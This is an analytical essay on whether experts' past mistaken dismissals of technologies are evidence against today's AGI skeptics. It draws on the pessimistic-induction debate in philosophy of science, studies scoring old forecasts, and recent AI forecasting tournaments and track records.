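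The same quotations would be much stronger evidence if they had been drawn at random. If experts are wrong 1 percent of the time, the chance that four randomly drawn forecasts all prove wrong is 0.01 to the fourth power, or 0.00000001. If experts are wrong 99 percent of the time, the chance is about 0.96. Four wrong forecasts out of four would therefore favor the 99 percent hypothesis by about 96 million to one, which would outweigh nearly any opinion a reader started with.

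One reader of Aird's essay defended small samples with an example from a book on measurement. If you have no idea what a jelly baby weighs, weighing just one tells you a great deal. Aird agreed, but replied that he worried less about the sample's size than about whether it was representative. The example works because you take the jelly baby from the packet at random. If a friend searches the packet for the most misshapen one, you learn how misshapen they can get, which corresponds to the possibility version of the argument.

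Aird's reasoning depends on there being many dismissals to search through. If experts are wrong 1 percent of the time and have made 1,000 dismissals, the chance that at least four were mistaken is about 99 percent. If they have made only 100, the chance is about 2 percent, so finding four mistakes would be strong evidence that experts are wrong more than 1 percent of the time. Scientists and engineers have surely dismissed many thousands of ideas over two centuries, so his conclusion holds for technology in general. It would be weaker for a small, well-defined group of forecasts.

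Selection also starts long before anyone compiles a list. People look for a technology's doubters because it succeeded, and few people look for the doubters of a machine they have never heard of. Editors then cut the qualifications, as the Otago Daily Times did with Rutherford's "in this way", and people repeat only the famous names. Even a random sample of quotations from an existing anthology would inherit all of these selection effects.

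Lists also count some events several times. A dozen quotations against flying machines all failed together in December 1903. *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies* (Saatsi 2005) retells an example from the philosopher Marc Lange. You join a ten-member board of directors and hear that its membership has changed 240 times in ten years. Nine members may have served throughout while one seat kept changing occupants, so you can't conclude that most of the board will be gone within a year. Similarly, forty failed dismissals could come from a few surprising technologies or a few people who habitually dismiss new technology, so you can't learn much from the total alone about how an ordinary expert does on an ordinary question.

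Aird also suggests that a biased search can count against the person who made it. If three authors look for expert blunders and all find the same ambiguous cases, clear ones may be hard to find. He calls this weak evidence. It is probably weaker than he thinks, because the three seem to have borrowed their cases rather than searched for them, and they missed better ones such as Bohr's and Tizard's.

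### Kokotajlo's two percent

The best reply to Aird came from the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who pointed out that handpicked cases can be informative if the set they come from is small enough. He argued that if there have been only 100 important technological advances, and aeroplanes and nuclear weapons are two of them, then there is at least a 2 percent chance that another important advance will catch almost the whole world by complete surprise. He thought the two might be among the twenty most important advances, which would raise the figure to 10 percent. Aird called this a good point that he had not considered.

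The logic is sound for the past hundred advances. Even a biased search can't find more surprises than there were, and nobody has checked the other 98, so the true number could be much higher. The figure is slightly less reliable as a minimum for the next technology, because even if the long-run rate of surprises were 1 percent, a hundred advances would produce two or more about a quarter of the time.

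A bigger difficulty is whether the two cases qualify as complete surprises. The press coverage of uranium in 1939 and Kelvin's letter show that both ideas were circulating years beforehand, so "complete surprise" is too strong. If only one case counts, the minimum is 1 percent. The choice of 100 is also somewhat arbitrary, since cutting the list to twenty multiplies the answer by five without any new evidence. Kokotajlo admits that he has no principled way to judge importance, and people may well rank a technology as important partly because it surprised everyone.

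Even if the 2 percent figure is right, it is the share of breakthroughs that surprised people, so it bears on how likely AGI is to surprise people if it is coming, not on whether it is coming. It also doesn't show that experts are poor judges. If they dismissed only 2 percent of the technologies that were coming and 90 percent of those that weren't, a dismissal would reduce a 10 percent chance to about a quarter of one percent, and experts would deserve far more trust than in either of the earlier examples.

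Kokotajlo's figure of 2 percent is more useful for the precautionary version of the argument. Anyone who waits to prepare for AGI until experts agree it is close accepts at least a 2 percent chance of being too late, which may be too much if the danger is grave enough.

He also proposed using a better sample, the technological jumps that AI Impacts had collected because they broke sharply with earlier trends. Researchers could then look up how much each one surprised people. Abrupt advances are probably more surprising than most, so the sample would still be biased toward surprises, but less so than a set of anecdotes that people remember because an expert looked foolish.

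### The same inference about scientific theories

Philosophers of science have had a very similar argument for much longer. Many theories that once worked well turned out to be false, and some philosophers infer that today's successful theories are probably false too. They call this inference the pessimistic induction.

An early version of this debate took place in Paris in the 1890s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*. Tolstoy and others maintained that scientific theories never last, and critics declared science bankrupt. In 1895 the physiologist Charles Richet answered with an example of a failed dismissal. Two chemists had written in 1823 that attempts to isolate the coloring matter of blood were so futile that it was almost certain nobody would ever find it. Forty years later, Richet noted, scientists had isolated haemoglobin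 and analysed it. He concluded that it is unreasonable to say of any scientific question that we will always fail to answer it. Richet was using past dismissals to argue about what is possible, more than a century before anyone applied that argument to AGI, and he was careful not to claim that people who say "never" are usually wrong.

The modern dispute began with Laudan (1981). *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* attacked scientific realists, who take a theory's success as evidence that it is at least roughly true. Laudan listed a dozen once-successful theories whose central terms we now think refer to nothing, including the crystalline spheres of medieval astronomy, the phlogiston theory of chemistry and the caloric theory of heat. He added, with an "I daresay", that one could find half a dozen of these for every successful past theory whose terms do refer to something. The Stanford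 Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks where this six-to-one ratio comes from. Laudan had not counted, and was relying on a list he had compiled to make a point and his impression of how much longer it could be.

Philosophers disagree about what Laudan's list was meant to prove. Saatsi thinks Laudan wanted to show only that success is not a reliable sign of truth, which could hold even if all our current theories were true. Others think he concluded that current theories are probably false. The argument from mistaken dismissals of technology has two similar versions, one concluding that experts' skepticism is uninformative and the other that today's AI skeptics are wrong.

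*Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy* (Lewis, 2001) argues that Laudan's conclusion doesn't follow even if his history is right. Lewis treats success as a test for truth, like a test for a disease, and calls it reliable if few false theories pass and few true ones fail. *Success and truth in the realism/anti-realism debate* (Wray, 2013) works through Lewis's numbers. Only five of 125 theories are true, and the test is right 80 percent of the time for both true and false theories. Four of the five true theories succeed, and so do 24 of the 120 false ones. That is six successful false theories for every successful true one, as Laudan said, even though the test is usually right. There are so many false theories that even a small proportion of them makes a long list.

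The same arithmetic applies in reverse to dismissals. Suppose that 120 of 125 technologies from a very inventive period arrive and five don't. Experts dismiss one in five of those that arrive, which is 24, and four of the five that don't. Six out of seven of their dismissals are therefore wrong, and even quotations drawn at random would be mostly mistakes. Yet these experts are good judges, because they are four times as likely to dismiss a technology that isn't coming as one that is. If they dismissed a technology thought to have a 10 percent chance of arriving, that estimate should fall to 2.7 percent.

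The argument that today's skeptics are wrong relies on the share of past dismissals that failed, and it has a serious problem even if that share is measured perfectly. The share depends partly on the experts' judgement and partly on how many of the technologies they considered were going to work anyway. Applying it directly to AGI assumes that AGI is as likely to arrive as those technologies were.

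Wray objects that Lewis has given realists very little, because they want to know whether the theories that pass the test are true, and in Lewis's own example six out of seven aren't. Even if one theory in ten were true and the test erred only one time in ten, half of the successful theories would be false. Wray's objection also has force for technology. If AGI belonged with those 125 technologies, its skeptics would probably be wrong, however discerning they were. But to show that it belongs there, one would have to look at AI itself, because the quotations provide no evidence of that.

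Magnus and Callender apply the point to the whole debate, accusing both sides of neglecting base rates. A ratio from past theories is evidence about present ones only if true theories are about as common now as they used to be, which realists deny. Random sampling doesn't solve this problem, which they compare to pouring half the balls from one urn into another and drawing only from the second. Even random draws are a guide to the balls left in the first urn only if both halves have the same mixture. Likewise, four random blunders from the history of technology would show that past experts did badly, but not whether present ones resemble them.

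Anyone who uses past failures to cast doubt on present judgments must show that our predecessors' unreliability is relevant to our own, as Roush (2010) says in *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction*. Kelvin was turning down a kite enthusiast in a letter, while a researcher answering a survey gives a probability and a date. The researcher's approach may be better or worse than Kelvin's, and Kelvin's record is poor evidence of which.

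### What a fair sample would look like

In 2013 the philosopher Moti Mizrahi tried to replace the list with a count. He searched for the word "theory" in dictionaries of biology, chemistry and physics and in a companion to the history of science, found 124 instances, and picked 40 at random. Only 15 percent were abandoned theories, or 27 percent counting those still under debate, far below six out of seven. *A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* (2015), a blog post by a philosopher who admired the attempt, objects that three of the four books describe current science and so are likely to leave out discarded theories. It adds that recent theories have had less time to run into contrary evidence.

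Both objections also apply to dismissals, though the first now biases the sample in the opposite direction. Reference books record what worked. Leaving out failed theories makes scientists look more reliable than they were, but leaving out failed machines also leaves out the experts who correctly dismissed them. A random sample from a history of technology would therefore make dismissals look worse than they are. The second objection, about time, still favors the experts, because a dismissal from last year has had only a year to be proved wrong.

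A better method is to sample technologies first and then look for the quotations. Saatsi reports that Lewis wanted something similar for theories, a random sample of false ones to see what proportion had been successful. For technology, one would take a random sample of those that arrived and find what proportion experts had dismissed, then do the same for those that didn't arrive. Dividing one proportion by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which doesn't depend on how many technologies arrived.

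The second set is harder to define. Saatsi says he can make no sense of a non-arbitrary collection of theories that are both false and unsuccessful. It could include only the proposals of eminent scientists, or everything in the journals. Failed technologies raise the same problem. If we count every perpetual-motion machine ever sent to a patent office, experts will look very accurate, since they dismiss nearly all of them. They will look much less accurate if we count only projects that serious engineers spent years on, which seems the closer comparison for AGI.

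Ruhmkorff argues in *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* that the history of science, if it supports pessimistic conclusions at all, will support them about a single field or method, such as some kinds of medical research with poor records. He also warns against treating successive failures as independent. If Hercule Poirot's first five suspects all have alibis, he should become more suspicious of the sixth rather than infer that nobody did it. For AI, Ruhmkorff's advice would mean looking at AI researchers' forecasts about AI and setting aside dismissals of other technologies, such as Kelvin's.

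Some philosophers doubt that base rates should be so central. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, replies that accusing realists of this fallacy assumes somebody picked the theory at random from a population, which nobody did. Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, defends the accusation against a different reply, by the philosopher Stathis Psillos, and thinks a purely probabilistic version of the realists' argument has dim prospects. Henderson's point applies to AGI. People discuss AGI because of particular things that AI systems have done, not because somebody picked it at random from 1,000 proposals. The 10 percent in the earlier calculation therefore can't simply be a frequency, and one has to defend it with evidence about AI.

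Even if somebody did collect a fair sample and it showed experts to be poor judges, that could at most cancel the effect of their dismissal of AGI. It couldn't make AGI more likely than it seemed before they spoke. Suppose you start from the 10 percent prior and think it equally likely that today's experts dismiss 30 percent or 80 percent of the technologies that will arrive. A dismissal then lowers your estimate to 6.4 percent. If the sample made you 90 percent sure that the rate was 80 percent, the same dismissal would lower it only to 8.5 percent. More evidence of the same sort would bring the figure closer to 9.0, and if the experts' opinions carried no information at all, it would stay at 10.

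How much a list of failed dismissals should change someone's probability depends on how much they were relying on skeptical experts. Someone who put the chance of AGI at 60 percent on other grounds, then lowered it to 33 percent out of respect for those experts, should go most of the way back up. Someone who already thought AGI unlikely on other grounds has little to revise.

Dismissals of technology are easier to check than the truth of scientific theories. Magnus and Callender remark that a true theory never shows further symptoms, as a sick patient eventually does, so there is no independent way to check the test. But anyone at the field can see whether an aeroplane leaves the ground, and a dismissal with a date attached can be judged when that date comes. A dismissal that says "never" is harder to score, because a single success refutes it but no number of years without one can conclusively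 confirm it.

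## How often do experts' dismissals of technology turn out wrong?

Researchers who check old forecasts have mostly scored predictions that a technology would arrive, rather than dismissals. If sixty of a hundred inventions that futurists predicted never appeared, we still wouldn't know how often the people who said "never" were right, because they may have been talking about other inventions. Of the larger studies, only the oldest reports separately on predictions that things would stay as they were.

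### Wise's predictions of no change

In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions Americans made in that period with what happened. According to O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, a textbook chapter, he gathered many forecasts that he could judge right or wrong, sorted them into 18 areas such as computers, factory automation and new materials, and calculated the percentage right in each. The results ranged from 18 percent, for 22 forecasts about housing technology, to 78 percent in the best area.

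Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on track to. General technical expertise improved accuracy weakly at best, and expertise in the particular subject made no difference. Predictions of no change were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change.

That last finding is the closest anyone has come to measuring how often dismissals turn out wrong. If fewer than half of all predictions came true, and predictions of no change did about as well as the rest, then roughly half of the no-change predictions failed, perhaps more.

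Taken literally, the finding is also odd, because it implies that changes people ruled out happened more often than changes they predicted. If 45 percent of each kind of prediction came true, then 45 of every 100 predicted changes happened, compared with 55 of every 100 that people ruled out. The two groups of predictions were probably about different things. A prediction of change is usually specific, so it can fail because a different change happened. Someone who expected office workers to commute by private aeroplane and someone who expected them to keep taking the tram could both be wrong.

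Half may be too high a figure for actual dismissals. A prediction that things will stay the same may only assume that people will go on doing what they do, without any expert calling a change impossible. Wise's predictions had also had between 36 and 86 years to go wrong by the time he published, and an error rate for dismissals means little unless we know how long they had to fail. If 2 percent of the dismissed technologies that haven't yet arrived do so each year, 18 percent of the dismissals will have failed after ten years and 64 percent after fifty, with no change in anybody's judgment.

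Wise's results on expertise are better evidence than any of the famous quotations for the version of the argument that says experts' forecasts are uninformative, because he didn't choose forecasts because they were wrong. But his results show only that experts did little better than other people, which could be true even if everyone's forecasts carried some information.

### What the failed promises imply

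In 1967 Herman Kahn, a military strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) examined how many had arrived in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight experts independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" About 45 of the hundred had an average rating of at least "Okay", the threshold for counting as accurate. The panel gave high ratings to the pervasive use of computers in business and very low ones to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

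Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident. Unlike Kelvin, they expected too much of technology, and their book alone contains many overly optimistic forecasts.

All hundred forecasts predict that a technology will arrive, so a skeptic who rejected every one in 1967 would have been right about 55 times and wrong about 45 by 2000. Real skeptics choose what to reject, so anyone with a little discernment would have been wrong less often. The technologies that experts dismiss are also presumably less promising, on average, than the ones that futurists call very likely. For both reasons, 45 percent is probably too high an error rate for dismissals made in 1967 across technology as a whole.

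About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than 50 percent. Someone who dismissed all the computer and communication forecasts would therefore have been wrong four times out of five. Albright attributes the difference to steady trends in computing that people could already see in 1967. Someone who groups AI with computers will therefore start with a much less favorable view of skeptics than someone who groups it with medicine or transport.

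*The Year 2000* does include some real dismissals. Kahn and Wiener added a list of ten "radical possibilities" that they did not expect by 2000, "or perhaps ever". Albright's panel didn't score those.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) is a broader study. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, commissioned it and chose 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts from them, all made at least ten years ahead, and could check the outcomes of 435. A forecast succeeded if the event came within 30 percent of the predicted interval, so an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. By that test, 47 of the 128 technology forecasts (37 percent) succeeded.

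These too are almost all predictions that something would arrive. They are harder than Albright's to use as evidence of how often skeptics were right, because a forecast also counted as wrong if the event came earlier than predicted, which doesn't support the skeptics.

Forecasts made by asking experts succeeded 10 times out of 61, the lowest rate among the methods with a reasonable sample. Nearly all of these forecasts come from a single 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The experts' success rate of 16 percent was slightly below the 21 percent that Mullins estimates for random guessing, by a margin that could be chance. Mullins concludes that every method did better than guessing, but the statistical test could only have detected a method that did worse.

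In Mullins's tables, only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts in the final analysis had come true at any date, and those 19 came true on average about six years before the experts expected. If experts generally erred in both directions like this, it would fit Yudkowsky's view that people can't tell what is close. But the scoring may account for some of the six-year gap. For example, the RAND report predicted that soldiers would carry lightweight rocket weapons by 1984, and the verifiers noted that the bazooka dated from 1942.

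Across all methods combined, events came early about as often as late. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013), the study on which Mullins modelled hers, had found the same. This is weak evidence against the idea that experts habitually describe technology as further off than it is, since events would then tend to arrive earlier than forecast. The evidence is weak because the people who made these forecasts expected the technology to come, and the data don't include the doubters.

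Fye and colleagues also found that experts are best at predicting whether an event will occur, while quantitative methods are best at predicting when. This is compatible with Wise's findings, because Wise compared experts with other people rather than with other methods. If this holds for dismissals, an expert's claim that a technology will never arrive deserves more attention than a claim that it won't arrive for fifty years.

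### How far to trust the scores

Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study while at Open Philanthropy, was disappointed with it and with the whole literature. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he observes that most arguments about whether such forecasting works are anecdotal, citing a few old forecasts that look prescient or a few that failed badly. He looked for better studies and found none free of serious problems.

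Some of Muehlhauser's complaints apply especially to dismissals. Old forecasts are often too vague to judge. One from 1964 expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that could pass IQ tests and do nothing else would count. "Moonshine" is even vaguer. Forecasters also rarely say how confident they are, and Fermi's "remote possibility" doesn't give a probability. This matters because someone who claims 50 percent confidence and is wrong half the time is as accurate as they claimed to be. Most studies also don't compare forecasters with a baseline, such as the score a simple method would have got on the same questions, so a skeptic who dismisses only absurd ideas can look like an excellent forecaster.

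In the notes to his review on Open Philanthropy's site, Muehlhauser criticizes Mullins's study in detail. The study treats every forecast as a claim that an event will first happen around a certain year. One forecast correctly said that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, but this dismissal doesn't fit the scheme because it gives no year of arrival. Muehlhauser thinks nobody should draw major conclusions from the results, though he suggests that others could rescore the forecasts by a different method. The negative forecasts in Mullins's spreadsheet could serve as a first sample of dismissals.

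He thinks the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies of political and economic forecasting come closest to avoiding these problems. In Tetlock's 2005 results, mostly on forecasts three to five years ahead, experts and non-experts were equally good at separating what would happen from what wouldn't, and the non-experts' stated probabilities were slightly closer to how often events actually happened. This agrees with Wise's finding on expertise, though Tetlock studied a different subject and used much better scoring.

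A forecaster's measured accuracy can depend heavily on who does the scoring. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited the inventor Ray Kurzweil with 86 percent accuracy on a list of predictions. The blogger Dan Luu checked the same list and got 7 percent. Luu also scored other well-known futurists, mainly on predictions that a technology would arrive, and found 3 percent accuracy for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10 percent for Patrick Dixon. Only the economist Bryan Caplan got a perfect score. He made very conservative predictions and bet against other people's bold ones.

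Luu took the futurists from a list on Wikipedia, then added people he remembered as having good records, including Caplan. Caplan's record, which looks like strong evidence for skeptics, is therefore a hand-picked success, just as Kelvin's is a hand-picked failure. Neither can show how often experts' dismissals of technology turn out wrong.

### Sudden leaps as a less biased sample

The sample that Kokotajlo proposed comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020. The researchers extended past trends in 38 measures of progress, such as the length of the longest bridge or the speed of a message across the Atlantic, and looked for points where progress was far ahead of the trend. With the atomic bomb, for instance, the energy released per unit weight of explosive jumped by about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

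Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained at least one clear leap of a century or more. AI Impacts describes this as something like an upper bound, because the researchers picked trends they thought likely to contain leaps. The LessWrong post *A prior for technological discontinuities* gives an idea of how much that choice matters. Its author looked at 50 technologies, found big discontinuities in 12, and guessed that a third of those would prove real on closer study. That makes 4 in 50, or 8 percent, which the author suspected was still too high.

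These rates cover the trends' whole histories, some of them centuries long. The average trend in the AI Impacts collection had 0.001 large, clear leaps per year, so someone who picked one of these trends and predicted no such leap in the next twenty years would have been wrong about 2 percent of the time.

The 2 percent figure gives a rough idea of how often technologies jump a century ahead of a trend, but it isn't the error rate for dismissals in general. The study doesn't record what any expert said, so somebody would still have to look up how surprised people were. A technology can also prove its doubters wrong without such a large jump. For example, the airspeed records in the collection run from 1903 to 1976 and contain one moderate jump, in 1956. They don't capture Kelvin's mistaken dismissal of flight, because nobody could keep such records until he had already been proved wrong.

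### What a proper count would need

To count properly, a researcher would choose a source in advance, such as every issue of certain engineering journals from 1890 to 1910 or every answer to a survey, and record every dismissal in it before looking up what happened. Surveys that offer "never" as an answer, as Etzioni's did, are especially useful because they collect dismissals while the outcome is still unknown.

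Such a search would also turn up correct dismissals. Scientists have rejected perpetual-motion machines for centuries, and none has ever worked. In 1989 two chemists announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature, and most physicists soon concluded that they hadn't. A question about later versions of that idea, posted on the forecasting site Metaculus and cited by Muehlhauser, is a model of how to score a dismissal. It asked whether either of two groups would produce fairly convincing evidence by the end of 2018 that its device gave off substantial excess heat. Two named people would decide, and three physicists would settle any disagreement. Neither group produced such evidence by the deadline.

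Each technology should count only once. The researcher should also keep separate tallies for "impossible", "impractical" and "not soon", since different events refute them.

| Dismissal | What refutes it | One that held | One that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Anyone doing it once | Perpetual motion | Tizard on the atomic bomb, 1939 |
| Impractical | People using it for the purpose in question | Rutherford on power from proton beams, 1933 | Newcomb on long-distance flying machines |
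| Not soon | Arrival before the stated date | Fusion power not significant by 2000 | Wilbur Wright's fifty years, if he said it |

A prediction of "not soon" can't be checked without a deadline. If the expert gave none, the researcher has to choose one, perhaps twenty years, and apply it to everybody. It would be sensible to report the results at ten and fifty years as well, because the choice of deadline can change them a lot.

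Such a count needn't be large. If five of fifty randomly chosen dismissals had turned out wrong, the true error rate would probably lie between about 3 and 22 percent. That range is wide, but it would be enough to refute Clarke's claim that distinguished scientists who call something impossible are very probably wrong.

None of the researchers discussed here counted how often experts' dismissals of technology turned out wrong. In 2019, Muehlhauser asked his readers to tell him about any study of varied long-range forecasts that avoided the usual problems. The only later evidence he mentions in the text comes from Tetlock's work on politics, in a note from March 2023.

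### The range of error rates

Existing studies suggest that experts' dismissals of technologies that serious people are working on, judged after a few decades, could be wrong anywhere from a few percent to somewhat over half of the time. The low end comes from AI Impacts' leaps and the high end from Wise's predictions of no change. The lower half of the range seems more likely, since even a skeptic who rejected Kahn and Wiener's entire list would have been wrong only 45 percent of the time.

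The record alone would show that today's AI skeptics are probably mistaken only if more than half of past dismissals had turned out wrong. Wise's data reach that rate only at the upper end. Albright's data reach it only in computing, and only for a skeptic who rejected everything on an optimist's list. Forecasts about AI itself would be a closer comparison than either dataset.

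## How accurate have AI skeptics and AI enthusiasts been?

Forecasts about AI look like a better reference class for today's skeptics than remarks about flight or fission. The forecasts concern the same technology, many come with a probability and a date, and researchers recorded some of them before anyone knew the outcome. They also include optimistic predictions, which the lists of failed dismissals leave out.

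But like the quotations against flying machines, many of these forecasts failed for a shared reason. In this case, language models have improved faster than people expected since 2022. Most of the forecasts that can be scored also cover only one to three years, and many concern test scores. Flight and fission were eventually achieved, whereas the only AGI forecasts scored so far are those whose dates passed without it. So the AI record is probably the better guide to what AI systems will be able to do in the next few years, but it is much less useful for predicting whether and when AGI will arrive.

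### The first optimists and their critic

For decades, AI skeptics were more accurate than enthusiasts. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Neither of the two broader predictions was close to coming true by its deadline.

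Simon and Minsky's best-known critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who compared AI research to alchemy in a 1965 paper for RAND and published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. He argued that human skill doesn't consist of following explicit rules, so programs built from such rules would stall. He was much closer to the truth than they were about the pace of progress. He was less accurate about particular feats, and in 1967 he lost a game of chess to a program called Mac Hack.

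Dreyfus's case resembles Rutherford's. The systems that eventually succeeded learn from examples rather than follow rules written by programmers, so he was largely right about the method of his day. Anyone who took his title to cover every method would have been badly wrong. His record also shows how much the choice of period matters, since someone who scored AI forecasts in 1990 would have concluded that skeptics are usually right.

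### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for which it recruited 169 people. Some were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in forecasting tournaments, and others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and good arguments, since it also wanted to know whether people who disagreed could persuade each other. The tournament ended shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

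Participants answered 172 questions, of which 38 had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the answers itself and published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of the questions were about how well AI would do on hard tests. Three of these covered MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top contest for high-school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

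| What happened | Probability superforecasters gave it | Probability domain experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress. The experts' probabilities implied that about one of these four outcomes would happen, but all four did. The superforecasters' forecasts were even less accurate. If the outcomes were independent, they would favor the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1, the product of the ratios between the two groups' probabilities in each row. But better language models raised all four scores together, so a fairer figure is probably not far above the ratio in a single row, which is between about 2 and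 4.

This is much better evidence of mistaken skepticism than a list of quotations, and it comes from good forecasters who had a reason to try hard.

On two other questions in the same tournament, participants made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The median forecasts were 0.32 million tonnes from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts, or 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

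In each of these cases the experts expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Over all the resolved questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the gap between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The 2.3 percent figure is therefore evidence that superforecasters were poor at forecasting AI, not that they are poor forecasters in general.

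Individual participants also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast did better than a typical individual by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that it beat the assumption of no change, but it didn't beat the trend. The institute explains that the simple methods did well because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. So a person who dismisses every dramatic possibility can score respectably on a mixed set of questions while being badly wrong about the one technology that is moving fast.

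The institute had also hoped to learn whose views about the distant future deserve more trust, so it compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, meaning that the most accurate forecasters, on AI progress and on other subjects, were about as worried about catastrophe as the rest. This could change when more questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

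### People who expected fast progress

The 2025 AI Digest survey shows how a more enthusiastic group did. Its 421 participants, most of whom had heard about it through AI Digest's posts and newsletter, forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Three quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that this would turn out extremely badly. They were enthusiasts about AI's capabilities, and most were worried about its risks.

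| Question | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard problems with checkable answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
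| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters were about right on the tests except for Cybench, where AI did much better than they expected. They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise, from "medium" to "high", its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI did raise it.

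The comparison with the 2022 tournament isn't quite fair, because predicting one year ahead is easier than predicting three. The later group had also seen ChatGPT and its successors, and OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent just after the survey opened. Even so, the group that expected fast progress did not greatly overestimate progress on any of the five tests.

Within this group, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 made bolder forecasts about the tests than those who expected it later. But the two camps were about equally accurate overall, and those who expected it later did very slightly better. So someone can expect human-level AI to take longer without underestimating the next year's models, perhaps because they think test scores are weak evidence of how close it is.

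### Marcus, Zitron and the missed deadlines

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known academic critic of language models, made seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025. By his own count, sixteen came true. Among other results, he reports that AGI didn't arrive, that GPT-5 was underwhelming and still made things up, and that few AI companies apart from the chipmaker Nvidia were making a profit.

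An outside grader has checked at least one of these predictions. Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a set of tasks he had agreed on with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Jessica Taylor, who grades AI predictions each year, marked that correct in *2025 in AI predictions*. Whether others, such as "underwhelming", came true depends on what people hoped for.

Marcus got sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions right, which is a good score, but much of it, like the perfect score Luu gave Caplan, comes from predicting that extreme claims would not come true. If "high confidence" means about 90 percent, Marcus should have expected to get about fifteen right. His record shows that he can tell hype from likely events a year ahead, which is useful, though anyone who had predicted "no AGI this year" every year since 1957 would have a longer record of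 correct predictions.

In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu says that Zitron, a newsletter writer and podcaster, has a much worse record. Luu chose him because he was the most widely cited AI skeptic Luu had come across. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without favoring right or wrong ones, then read the posts behind them and removed any predictions that nobody could check. He concludes that Zitron has been wrong on roughly everything and that Zitron's reasoning was as bad as his predictions.

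Many of the examples are about business. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue rose 22 percent that year and 22 percent again the next. He thought Google's goal of 500 million Gemini users was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should lose his job over it, but the app had 750 million by the deadline. He also argued in 2024 that models had stopped improving because nobody could reduce their errors any further.

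Luu says he has no strong position for or against AI progress, and his low scores for Kurzweil and other futurists support that. But he clearly finds Zitron exasperating, and his rules for which predictions to count affect the result. For instance, he left out Zitron's prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money, because it was almost certain to come true. That seems fair, though it removes a prediction that did come true.

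One prominent skeptic scored 94 percent and another scored close to zero, but the first graded himself and a critic graded the second. Even allowing for this, their accuracy clearly differs, and AI skeptics are too varied a group to have a single track record.

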